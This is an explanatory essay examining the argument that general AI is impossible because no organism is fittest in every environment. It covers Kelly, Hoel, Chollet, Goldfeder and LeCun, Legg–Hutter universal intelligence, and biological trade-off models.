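# The "no universal organism" argument against general artificial intelligence

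## The argument and its five premises

The "no universal organism" argument against general artificial intelligence starts from evolutionary biology. No species does best in every environment, and several writers have inferred that no mind, natural or artificial, could do best at every problem. The fullest statement is an essay by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, written in July 2017 and later republished in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel asks the reader to picture a creature that tolerates heat better than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, is hardier than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal that can survive drying out and freezing), divides faster than bacteria and hunts better than a pack of orcas. Such a creature is easy to define as whatever has the highest fitness everywhere, but Hoel writes that nobody could build it. He thinks the same of superintelligence, by which he means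 an entity that would make humans seem like children at the least and ants at the most.

Hoel calls the imaginary creature a "superorganism". Biologists already use that word for ant and bee colonies, so "universal organism", a phrase he also uses, is less confusing. A universal organism is an imagined organism at least as fit in every environment as the species best adapted to it. If $w(o,e)$ stands for the fitness of organism $o$ in environment $e$, then $u$ is a universal organism when $w(u,e) \ge w(o,e)$ for every species $o$ and every environment $e$. (Hoel's own wording asks for strictly higher fitness, which changes little.)

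### The vocabulary

Fitness here means an organism's expected success at leaving offspring in a given environment, not its strength or health. A polar bear has high fitness on Arctic sea ice and next to none in the Sahara. A niche is the range of conditions and resources in which a species can maintain its population. A specialist does well in few environments, like the koala, which lives almost entirely on eucalyptus leaves. A generalist, like the brown rat, does at least tolerably in many. Both terms can be applied to machines by replacing environments with tasks, so a chess program is a specialist, and a chatbot that also writes code and drafts letters is a generalist.

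A trade-off is a gain in one environment or task that causes a loss in another. A polar bear's thick fur involves a trade-off because the insulation that keeps the bear warm on the ice would overheat it in the desert. The bear would also starve on eucalyptus leaves, but that is not a trade-off of thick fur, because the fur doesn't cause it. Many trade-offs come from a limited budget, meaning the total resource a system can divide among its functions. For example, energy that a plant puts into seeds cannot also go into roots. For a computer program, the budget might be time, computation or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network).

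Generalists such as the brown rat exist, but they are far from universal. A universal organism would have to do as well as the rat in the sewer, the koala in the eucalyptus tree and the orca at sea.

### Four versions, 2017 to 2026

The recent discussion starts with Kevin Kelly's essay *The AI Cargo Cult*, published in *Wired* in April 2017. Kelly was answering people who expect AI systems to become so much smarter than humans that they take over jobs and resources. He thinks these people picture intelligence as a single line, like loudness in decibels, with a small animal at one end, a genius further along and the machine somewhere far beyond. He compares this to the old ladder of evolution, which rises from fish to reptiles to mammals to humans. Biologists have a better picture, he writes, in a circular chart by David Hillis of the University of Texas, which has the earliest life at the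 centre and every living species on the rim. Cockroaches, ferns and humans are all on the rim and are equally evolved, since each comes at the end of an unbroken chain of three billion years of successful reproduction.

Kelly argues that minds cannot be ranked on a ladder either. If intelligence were a single quantity, he says, one could rank eight animals by it, including the squirrel, parrot, octopus and gorilla, but no scientific evidence supports any such ranking. Squirrels remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, but they are less intelligent in other ways. If intelligence has many dimensions, a designer has to choose among them, because of what Kelly calls an engineering maxim that nobody can optimise every dimension at once. He says a general-purpose mind could do many things passably but could not outperform specialised ones. He supports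 this with the example of industrial machinery. After two hundred years, machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

Hoel's essay followed three months later. He found Kelly's objections sensible but thought most of them came from one underlying disagreement about what intelligence is. On the view he calls "deistic", intelligence is effectively a single variable, running from rocks to something close to omniscience. His example is a scale in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that rises from mice to Einstein and beyond. (He does not mean the label as a criticism.) On the "evolutionary" view, an intelligence is an adaptation to a small portion of the space of all possible problems, and different intelligences coexist as species do, with one program flying the plane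 and another filtering spam. Hoel's image for this comes from the last paragraph of *On the Origin of Species*, where Darwin describes a tangled bank of plants, birds, insects and worms.

Hoel concedes that superintelligence has a respectable definition. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed scoring an agent by its performance on all possible problems, with simple problems counting for more, and a superintelligence would be anything that scores extremely high. Every human, including Einstein, scores badly, because most possible problems resemble finding the two pixels of the same colour on a television screen. Hoel argues that this definition brings us no closer to having a superintelligence, just as defining a universal organism, which is equally easy, brings us no closer to having one.

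Hoel thinks the same obstacle stands in the way of both. He calls it the No Free Lunch principle, a loose generalisation of the no free lunch theorem, according to which all learning or search methods perform equally when averaged uniformly over all possible problems. He does not rest his case on the theorem itself, because its assumptions limit where it applies. His principle is broader and vaguer: whatever adapts an organism or a neural network to one job implicitly handicaps it at another. So no single brain or network will do all of the following: play perfect Go, move with agility, bluff at poker, factor immense numbers and plan world domination. Hoel also concludes that evolution has no end state, and that a superintelligence would stop a process that otherwise keeps producing Darwin's "endless forms", because environments keep changing and each adaptation makes an organism worse at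 something else.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an early reply to both writers, treats Hoel as expanding Kelly's argument and stating outright a principle that Kelly only hinted at. It also attributes to Hoel two points that are missing from the republished essay. The first is that the aspects of cognition are like sliders, mostly coupled so that pushing one up pulls another down (better attention might reduce memory). The second is the example of savants, who have one extraordinary ability and serious deficits in others. Both points concern trade-offs within a single human mind, whereas the universal organism concerns trade-offs between species.

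François Chollet, the creator of the Keras deep learning library, published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in late 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered it almost paragraph by paragraph in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The reply quotes Chollet's claim that the intelligence of an octopus is specialised in the problem of being an octopus, and the intelligence of a human in the problem of being human. Chollet claimed that general intelligence does not exist, citing the no free lunch theorem, and added that every known intelligent system is highly specialised. He also imagined a newborn human brain placed in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He doubted that it would learn to use its eight limbs or survive for more than a few days, because a human brain comes with fixed expectations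 of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues revived the argument in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. One co-author, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, had publicly argued over the same question with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two months earlier. The paper begins with the claim that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. On this view, people are good at what mattered for their survival, and they feel general because they are blind to everything else. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better.

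Goldfeder and colleagues then explain why specialists outperform generalists, a view they sum up in the slogan that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. They cite ecological papers for the claim that organisms face persistent trade-offs between niches. By the same reasoning, they argue, a system that spends finite energy on a finite set of tasks can reasonably be expected to outperform one that spreads the energy over infinitely many. If a budget $B$ is split evenly among $n$ tasks, each task gets $B/n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

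### What each author denies

The four versions have different targets, and it is easy to lose track of this because they share so many examples.

Kelly denies that "smarter than humans" is a meaningful description, or that any one entity will do everything people do better than people do it. He accepts that machines will exceed people in many dimensions and says they already do in arithmetic and memory. He expects a great variety of alien minds that are "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

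Hoel's main target is god-like superintelligence. In a second essay, *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, which is undated but later than the first, he allows for a more modest possibility, that someone might build a machine more intelligent than a human at just the problems humans are good at. He compares this to one organism outcompeting another for the same niche. He then grants, for the sake of argument, a machine a hundred times smarter than a human in every domain that people engage in, and argues that it still could not conquer the world. For example, a superintelligence that has only its king and pawns loses at chess to a mediocre player, and one that starts a match of the strategy game StarCraft thirty seconds late would probably lose to a great player. This argument is about how much intelligence can achieve, and it does not depend on any premise about universal organisms.

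Chollet rejects the intelligence explosion hypothesis, in which someone builds a "seed" AI slightly better than humans at general problem-solving, the seed designs a better AI, and the loop soon leaves human intelligence far behind. In a later interview, excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he again describes this recursive loop as the idea he was questioning. His denial of general intelligence was a step toward that conclusion, and a reader can accept one without the other. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, writing in December 2017, agreed with Chollet that individuals who changed history typically did so through more than intelligence, but thought that scientific progress does build on itself and accelerate.

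Goldfeder and colleagues have the narrowest target, which is the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) and its use as the field's goal. They are not sceptical about powerful machines. They propose a replacement goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks beyond the human range. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. The system need not have mastered all the human tasks at once, and they expect it to work through specialised modules. This is still close to what Kelly said would never exist, although Goldfeder and colleagues use much the same argument from trade-offs. Kelly takes specialisation to limit what any single entity can do, while Goldfeder and colleagues take it to be a better way to build one.

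### What Hoel and Chollet have said since

Hoel added an undated note to the republished essay, which Club Troppo's *Why AI isn't coming for us any time soon* quoted in May 2022. In the note, he stands by the No Free Lunch principle and still thinks true superintelligence is impossible because it contradicts the broad lessons of evolutionary theory. But he also writes that deep learning has made a lot of progress, that individual agents now do very well across multiple tasks without the switching between modules he had described, and that he expects to see human-equivalent "general" AI in his lifetime. He still doubts that superintelligence would have the genie-like powers that Bostrom and others attribute to it.

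This concession means that Hoel's argument no longer counts against general AI as most people use the phrase, but only against a machine that would be best, or nearly perfect, at everything.

He went further on the podcast EconTalk in March 2023. He said that the large language models of the day were arguably already more general than the vast majority of people, but that they lacked intelligence, since they were unreliable and made up sources. He thought that by 2025 or 2030 there could be systems more general than a human being and as intelligent as any living person, "perhaps far more intelligent". He also suggested that people might differ only slightly in intelligence, with room for things vastly more intelligent. This is much closer to the picture he had called deistic than to the tangled bank. According to EconTalk's summary, *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI*, he described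 AI as a threat to the whole species, although six years earlier he had written that people radically overblew the risk of superintelligence.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some scope of tasks, given its prior knowledge and experience. He described human intelligence as "general" only in a limited sense, which is a milder claim than saying that general intelligence does not exist. Goldfeder and colleagues object that limited generality is a contradiction in terms, but admit that their own definition resembles his more than anyone else's.

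### The argument in numbered form

The argument has five premises and two conclusions, put together here from the writings of the four authors, none of whom sets it out as a list.

1. Scope premise: a general intelligence would have to match the best specialist at every problem.
2. Observation premise: evolution has produced no universal organism.
3. Trade-off premise: the reason is that adapting to one environment necessarily lowers fitness in others.
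4. Mapping premise: intelligence stands to problems as fitness stands to environments, so the same limit applies.

   Conclusion: a general intelligence is impossible.

5. Competition premise: specialists would displace a generalist that did exist.

   Further conclusion: even a system that was merely good at many things would not keep its place.

The observation premise is the evidence, and the trade-off premise is the explanation offered for it. The conclusion is deduced from the explanation. Suppose a universal organism were possible. It would do at least as well as an orca in every environment and better in some, such as the desert. Changing from the orca's design to the universal organism's would then bring gains in some environments and losses in none, which the trade-off premise rules out. The mapping premise allows the same reasoning with a chess program in place of the orca and problems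 in place of environments, so no agent could match every specialist at its own problem. The scope premise then gives the name "general intelligence" to this impossible agent.

The competition premise is separate from this chain. It concerns generalists that can exist, such as the brown rat or the Swiss-army knife, and it would still matter to a reader who rejected the scope premise as too demanding.

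| Premise | Kelly | Hoel | Chollet, as quoted by MIRI | Goldfeder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Yes, for a mind that maximises every mode of thinking | Yes, for superintelligence | In another form: the test is beating chance across all possible problems | Yes, for any definition that claims true generality |
| Observation | By analogy: no one machine beats a person at everything | Yes, with the universal organism itself | By analogy: all known intelligent systems are specialised | In part: generalist organisms never have the ideal traits for any one environment |
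| Trade-off | Yes, as a maxim of engineering | Yes, mostly hedged | No, he uses the no free lunch theorem | Yes, hedged, with a finite budget added |
| Mapping | Yes, the maxim covers everything "made or born" | Yes, outright | Implied by the octopus comparison | Yes, AI systems are "not exempt" |
| Competition | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only Hoel relies on all five premises in roughly the form given here. He states the mapping premise most plainly in the second essay, where he calls intelligence "very similar to fitness" when viewed globally. On competition, he wrote in 2017 that specialists that give up ability in some domains to gain it in others would beat any general intelligence, and that narrow neural networks were already beating humans in this way. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly argue that in markets, a model that costs too much, or is too unreliable or inaccurate in the domains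 that matter, will lose out to systems that fit those domains better.

The word "necessarily" in the trade-off premise is stronger than what its defenders usually write. Hoel says it is "probably" the case that a gain in one environment necessarily brings a loss in others, and that a helpful mutation will "often, perhaps always" cause harm elsewhere, though he drops the hedge by the end of his essay. Goldfeder and colleagues say that improvement in one niche "often" reduces performance in another. The numbered version keeps "necessarily" because the conclusion doesn't follow without it. If gains only often brought losses, one could still turn the orca into something better in every environment by choosing only the gains that brought none.

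## What "general" and "universal" can mean

The scope premise holds that a general intelligence would have to match the best specialist at every problem. Most people mean something weaker by "general intelligence". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), quotes a typical definition from Google DeepMind, which describes artificial general intelligence as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. An AI could meet that definition and still be worse than some specialist at every one of those tasks.

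"General" and "universal" can mean at least four things: being best at every problem, scoring well on average over all computable environments, being competent across a broad set of tasks, or being able to learn a broad set of tasks. The scope premise is true only if "general" means best at every problem.

### Best at every problem

An agent is best at every problem if no other agent does better in any environment. A universal organism would have the same property, with fitness in place of problem-solving. No agent can have this property, and showing why doesn't require biology. Suppose two environments look identical and begin with a choice between two buttons. In one, the left button gives the maximum reward forever and the right button gives nothing forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. Whichever button an agent presses, an agent that pressed the other one would do better in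 one of the two environments.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a more general result of this kind. They showed that every agent is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, roughly those that a computer program could simulate. This means that no rival does at least as well as the agent in every such environment and strictly better in at least one. To prove this, they take an agent and a supposedly superior rival and find a situation in which the two would act differently. They then construct a "buddy environment", which leads up to that situation and gives full reward forever for the agent's choice and none for any other. The rival does worse there, so it isn't superior.

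The sceptics are therefore right that the trade-off premise holds across all computable environments. A change that helps an agent in one must hurt it in another. But the theorem also covers an agent that never does anything. No human does at least as well as that agent in every computable environment, because some environments punish any action. A standard by which no human outranks an inactive agent is of little use for deciding which minds are general.

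Hoel uses several standards of generality in his essay in The Intrinsic Perspective. He first requires the universal organism to have the highest fitness everywhere, then only high fitness everywhere. Later, he doubts that any integrated system could perform all functions perfectly. When he argues that specialists would displace a general intelligence, he assumes for the sake of discussion that a broadly competent system exists, one that "did okay" across a very broad domain of problems.

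### A high average over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter's measure, which Hoel mentions, replaces "best everywhere" with a weighted average. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

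The symbols have the following meanings.

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.
- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives probabilities for what the agent observes next and how much reward it gets. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right.
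- $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, the reference machine.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.

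An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Some uneven weighting is unavoidable, since nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify this one by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. People asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

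A specialist scores very low on this measure. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a high reward in the chess environment, but chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. That agent picks the action that looks best 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise.

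They were less sure about people. A human should spot the pattern in an extremely simple environment, but much of the brain is set up to process signals from human sense organs, and they wondered whether some machine learning algorithms might score as well. Hoel gives Einstein a low score because humans are bad at most possible problems, but this gives every problem equal weight. As *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost entirely determine the score. Hoel may still be right about Einstein, but he would need to show that people do badly in the simple environments.

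Goldfeder and colleagues reject the measure for a different reason, classing it as "not feasible" because strong ability over so vast a set of tasks would take unlimited resources. They argue that each task's share of finite resources shrinks to zero, but this assumes an even split, and Legg and Hutter's weights are far from even. An agent could devote half its resources to the simplest environment, a quarter to the next and so on forever, and every environment would get some. Complicated environments would get almost none, but they add very little to the score.

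The top scorer is AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected reward given these weights. No one can build AIXI because it is not computable. $K$ is not computable either, so nobody can calculate an exact score for anything, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes building a practical test from the measure as "not straightforward".

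More seriously, the ranking depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some choice of machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They admit that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. Legg and Hutter had expected switching between simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. That may well be true, but neither paper gives a satisfactory way to identify the natural machines. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. An agent can therefore have a high average score, but only relative to a particular choice of weights.

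### Competence and learning across a broad set of tasks

An agent has broad competence if it can already do many tasks at least tolerably, and broad learning ability if it can become good at many tasks it can't yet do. Legg and Hutter illustrate the difference by asking whether a young child, who learns quickly but can do very little, is as intelligent as an adult. They think the disagreement is about how much time the agent has to succeed. Handling a hard task immediately depends on experience, while handling it eventually may take hardly any intelligence, since trying a vast number of solutions might work. Any useful notion of broad learning therefore needs a time limit.

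They also compare Deep Blue with Garry Kasparov, the world champion it defeated in 1997. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, and Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI in much the same way, by whether the system must be able to do tasks from the start or learn to do them. They also sort definitions by scope, which can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Their own goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is a form of broad learning.

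| | Best at every problem | High average over computable environments | Broad competence | Broad learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | Unknown | Yes, over the tasks people care about | Yes |
| Octopus | No | Unknown | In its own surroundings | Some, over a narrower range |
| Chess engine such as Deep Blue | No | Very low | No | No |
| Language model of 2026 | No | Unknown | Yes for text and code, unevenly | In part |

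Some of these entries are judgement calls. An octopus navigates, finds food and mates, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that we share this broad way of life with it, although its goals are hard for us to understand. It is competent at a range of tasks, but a person would think to test few of them.

Language models are harder to place because they do much better on competence than on learning. A model can pick up a new task from a few examples in a conversation, but it doesn't normally retain what it learned. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* (Bouchard, 2025) reports that Hassabis counts continual learning among the missing abilities, because current models gain lasting knowledge only every few months, through a new training run. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models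 AGI, but that they still can't learn from experience (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*). Hassabis told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). The models have improved since, so "in part" may already be too low.

### A machine that is best at nothing

Suppose there are only three tasks, each scored out of 100, and five agents.

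| | Task A | Task B | Task C | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in A | 95 | 20 | 20 | 45 |
| Specialist in B | 20 | 95 | 20 | 45 |
| Specialist in C | 20 | 20 | 95 | 45 |
| Human | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Machine | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

On every task, some specialist beats the machine by 15 points, so the machine is never the best and fails the scope premise's test completely. But it also beats the human by 20 points on every task. The specialists' scores of 95 don't matter to someone who worries, or hopes, that machines will outperform people.

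The plain average gives each task equal weight, which is arguably arbitrary, and changing the weights can change how the specialists rank. If task A has weight $w$ and the other two share the rest, the specialist in A averages $95w + 20(1-w)$, or $20 + 75w$. It overtakes the human once $w$ passes about 0.53 and the machine once $w$ passes 0.8. But no choice of weights puts the human ahead of the machine, because the machine scores higher on every task.

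The computer scientist Ed Felten made this point against Kelly in 2017, in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, published by CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton. Felten thought it was an open question whether machine intelligence is inherently multi-dimensional, as Kelly held. But he argued that even if it is, "smarter than humans" still means something.

Felten's example is playing center field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting accurately, hitting with power and other skills. Every center fielder in the major leagues is vastly better at the job than Felten because they are far better at each of these skills, so the comparison doesn't require deciding how much throwing counts against running. Felten added that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's objections were correct, since it would only have to outperform us. He expected machines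 to overtake people gradually, in more and more dimensions.

A reader replied that we know the component skills of a center fielder fairly well and can measure them objectively, and asked whether the same is true of intelligence. The objection is fair, because Felten's conclusion depends on the quality of the list of skills. It is much less of a problem when the list is concrete, such as the tasks in a particular job.

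The three-task example shows that a machine could be best at nothing and still beat people at everything, but it doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine. A defender of the trade-off premise could say that the tasks allow a total of only 180, which humans already reach with their three 60s. Any gain on one task would then require a loss on another, and the machine's total of 240 would be impossible. But this assumes that humans are already at the limit, which the absence of a perfect all-rounder doesn't establish. A reader raises the same objection in a comment under Hoel's essay in The Intrinsic Perspective. The reader grants that there may be a boundary at which every improvement makes something else worse, but says humans could be a long way from it, since they are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems.

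### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 LeCun said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", and called the concept "complete BS". He objected that people use the term for human-level intelligence, which he considers specialised. Humans are terrible at chess, he said, because they lack the memory and speed to search the tree of possible moves. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both sides of the argument that followed.

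Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree around what it is learning. But he argued that, in theory, the architecture of a general system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, like a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer). He described human brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines. On chess, he found it amazing that people with brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game at all, as well as science and the Boeing 747. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

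In a 2026 paper, Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, reply that there is no confusion between "general" and "universal", because humans are neither. Like Legg and Hutter, they take "universal" to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments. They take Hassabis's "general" to mean adapting to any computable task given time and resources. They doubt that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines. Even if brains are, they argue, a person with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

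Hassabis is right that generality and universality differ, but his definition of "general" is too easy to satisfy because it asks only for broad learning with no time limit. An ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, and with unlimited time and memory it could run any learning program, but that doesn't make it a general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues are right to restore the limits, but their own standard is too hard to satisfy. Any finite system, including the superhuman adaptable system they want to build, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

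Neither standard separates Kasparov from Deep Blue. To tell them apart, we have to ask how many of the tasks we care about each can learn in a reasonable time, and LeCun and Hassabis may largely agree on this question. The LessWrong post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* notes that LeCun denies there is such a thing as AGI but accepts that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", as the machine with three 80s would.

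### Generality without a single scale

Sceptics have a better reply than the scope premise. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call an intelligence more general the broader its range of goals and environments. Agents can be strong in some goals and environments and weak in others, so generality is a matter of degree along a huge number of dimensions. Reducing it to a single number requires dividing the world into types of task and deciding how much each type counts, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no non-arbitrary way to do this. One model might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, would give a very different result.

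They also think we choose tests that favour us. People can't detect electric fields in water, and almost all our plans would quickly fail in the deep sea or interstellar space. Marking down a language model for failing in a desert without a power source would be as unfair as marking down people for swimming worse than dolphins.

This is a good objection to putting mice, Einstein and a future machine on one line. Leike and Hutter's result about reference machines supports it, because even the most principled attempt at a single scale can produce very different rankings. The objection also counts against some easy dismissals of AI. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has made an error no person would make, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think we can infer little about its overall ability from that error alone, just as we can infer little about ours from our susceptibility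 to optical illusions. They think a machine's high score on an IQ test is equally weak evidence of its overall ability.

Even without a single scale, one agent can be better than another at everything on a given list, as the center fielder is. The weights matter only when each agent is better at something. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages over machines as long as our architectures differ. They consider an AI with superhuman strengths and some remaining deficits much more likely than one that outperforms us in virtually all intellectual tasks.

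That is a forecast about architectures, and it doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions, since a machine could be ahead in all of them. It becomes more plausible as one divides tasks more finely, because with fine enough divisions people will nearly always still be better at something. A machine that beats people at recognising objects in general, for example, may still do worse on some odd category of photographs.

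How reassuring this is depends on which advantages people keep. They could keep hundreds of small ones forever, and machines could still be better at most of the work that people now do for a living. A company deciding whether to replace its translators will compare the machine with them at translation, and it doesn't need a universal scale of intelligence to do that.

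## Whether fitness in one environment costs fitness in others

The machine with three 80s can exist only if an agent can get better at one task without getting worse at another. Under the trade-off premise, organisms cannot do the equivalent. Hoel's essay in The Intrinsic Perspective offers no biological experiments to support this claim, but biologists have been testing it for decades. Cooper (2000) asked in his doctoral dissertation, *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, whether adaptation to a specific environment necessarily causes losses in others, which is almost exactly Hoel's question. He also asked an equally important question, which genetic mechanism causes any such losses.

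### Why biologists expect trade-offs

In 1979 the ecologist Richard Law described a "Darwinian demon", an organism that maximises every component of fitness at once. It would reproduce as soon as it was born, have endless offspring and never die. The demon closely resembles the universal organism, but it might do all this in only one environment. Some biologists also call the universal organism a Darwinian demon. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, use the term for a single genotype optimised across all conditions.

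No organism is best at everything, so something must limit evolution, and the usual explanation is that organisms have limited resources. *An Experimental Test of Evolutionary Trade-Offs During Temperature Adaptation* (Bennett and Lenski, 2007) quotes a version of this explanation from Darwin, who argues that natural selection will shrink any structure that has become less useful, because an individual benefits from not wasting food on it.

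Richard Levins graphed this idea in the 1960s. Each phenotype (combination of body and behaviour) that a species could have is a point, with its fitness in a hot environment on one axis and its fitness in a cold environment on the other. Levins called the set of all these points a fitness set. A universal organism for the two environments would be in the top right corner, at least as fit as any other phenotype in both. If that corner is empty, the species has to compromise, and how good the compromise can be depends on the shape of the set's upper right edge. Some phenotypes do nearly as well in each environment as its specialist if the edge bulges outward, but every compromise is mediocre if the edge curves inward.

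If each species is plotted by its fitness in heat and in cold, only those on the outer edge of the cloud of points must lose fitness in the cold to gain it in the heat, since species inside the cloud can improve in both.

A simple calculation produces both shapes of edge. Suppose an organism devotes a share $x$ of its resources to functions that help in the heat and the remaining $1-x$ to functions that help in the cold. Its fitness is $x^a$ in the heat and $(1-x)^a$ in the cold, where the exponent $a$ determines how fitness increases with the share devoted to each.

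| Exponent | Even split: fitness in each environment | Specialist: fitness at home and away | Specialist's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 2$ | 0.25 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |
| $a = 1$ | 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |
| $a = 0.5$ | 0.71 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |

With $a = 2$, half the budget yields only a quarter of the benefit, as with a venom that has little effect until the dose is nearly lethal. With $a = 0.5$, half the budget yields 71% of the benefit, because the first units of investment help the most, as with the first layer of fur.

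The trade-off is equally strict in every row, because any increase in $x$ lowers fitness in the cold. Yet with $a = 0.5$ the generalist has a higher average fitness than either specialist, and with $a = 0.1$ it would reach about 0.93 in each environment. It never quite matches a specialist in that specialist's own environment, so a universal organism is impossible in this model. But Kelly's claim that a general-purpose mind could do many things only passably doesn't follow from unavoidable trade-offs alone, because it also requires a large enough $a$.

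Averaging fitness works for an organism whose offspring scatter across both environments. If the environment switches from one generation to the next, a lineage's fitnesses multiply. Over two generations, the specialist's lineage has a fitness of $1 \times 0$ and dies out at the first switch, while even the poor compromise at $a = 2$ has $0.25 \times 0.25$. So a specialist that easily wins in a steady environment can lose to a mediocre generalist in a changing one, which is a problem for the competition premise.

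In the model, whatever helps in the heat is useless in the cold. Real organisms devote much of their resources to functions that help almost everywhere, such as copying DNA and building proteins. If 80% of resources go to these shared functions, an organism that splits the rest evenly between heat and cold benefits from 90% of its resources in each environment. A specialist benefits from 100% in its own environment and 80% in the other. The trade-off still exists, but it is small, and any improvement in the shared functions helps in both environments.

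The model also gives every organism the same budget. A generalist with twice the budget could put one full unit into each of two environments and match the ordinary specialist in each, whatever the value of $a$. A specialist with twice the budget would still beat this generalist in the specialist's own environment, with a fitness of $2^a$. To match the ordinary specialists in $n$ environments, a generalist would need $n$ times the budget. A bigger budget rarely comes without drawbacks, since a bigger body needs more food and usually takes longer to grow.

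### How unequal budgets hide trade-offs

Unequal budgets also make trade-offs hard to see. Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong published the standard model of this in 1986. In their model, each individual acquires a total amount of resources, $T$, and allocates a share $p$ of it to one trait, such as egg production, and the rest to another, such as survival. The two traits are then $pT$ and $(1-p)T$. With $T$ fixed, an individual can raise one trait only by lowering the other. But if $p$ and $T$ vary independently from one individual to the next, the covariance between the traits (positive when they tend to rise together, negative when one tends to fall as the other rises) is

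$$m(1-m)\,\sigma_T^2 \;-\; \sigma_p^2\,(\mu_T^2 + \sigma_T^2)$$

Here $m$ is the average share, $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance of the share, and $\mu_T$ and $\sigma_T^2$ are the mean and variance of the total. The covariance rises with variation in total resources and falls with variation in how individuals divide them. When totals vary enough compared with shares, the traits correlate positively even though every individual faces the trade-off.

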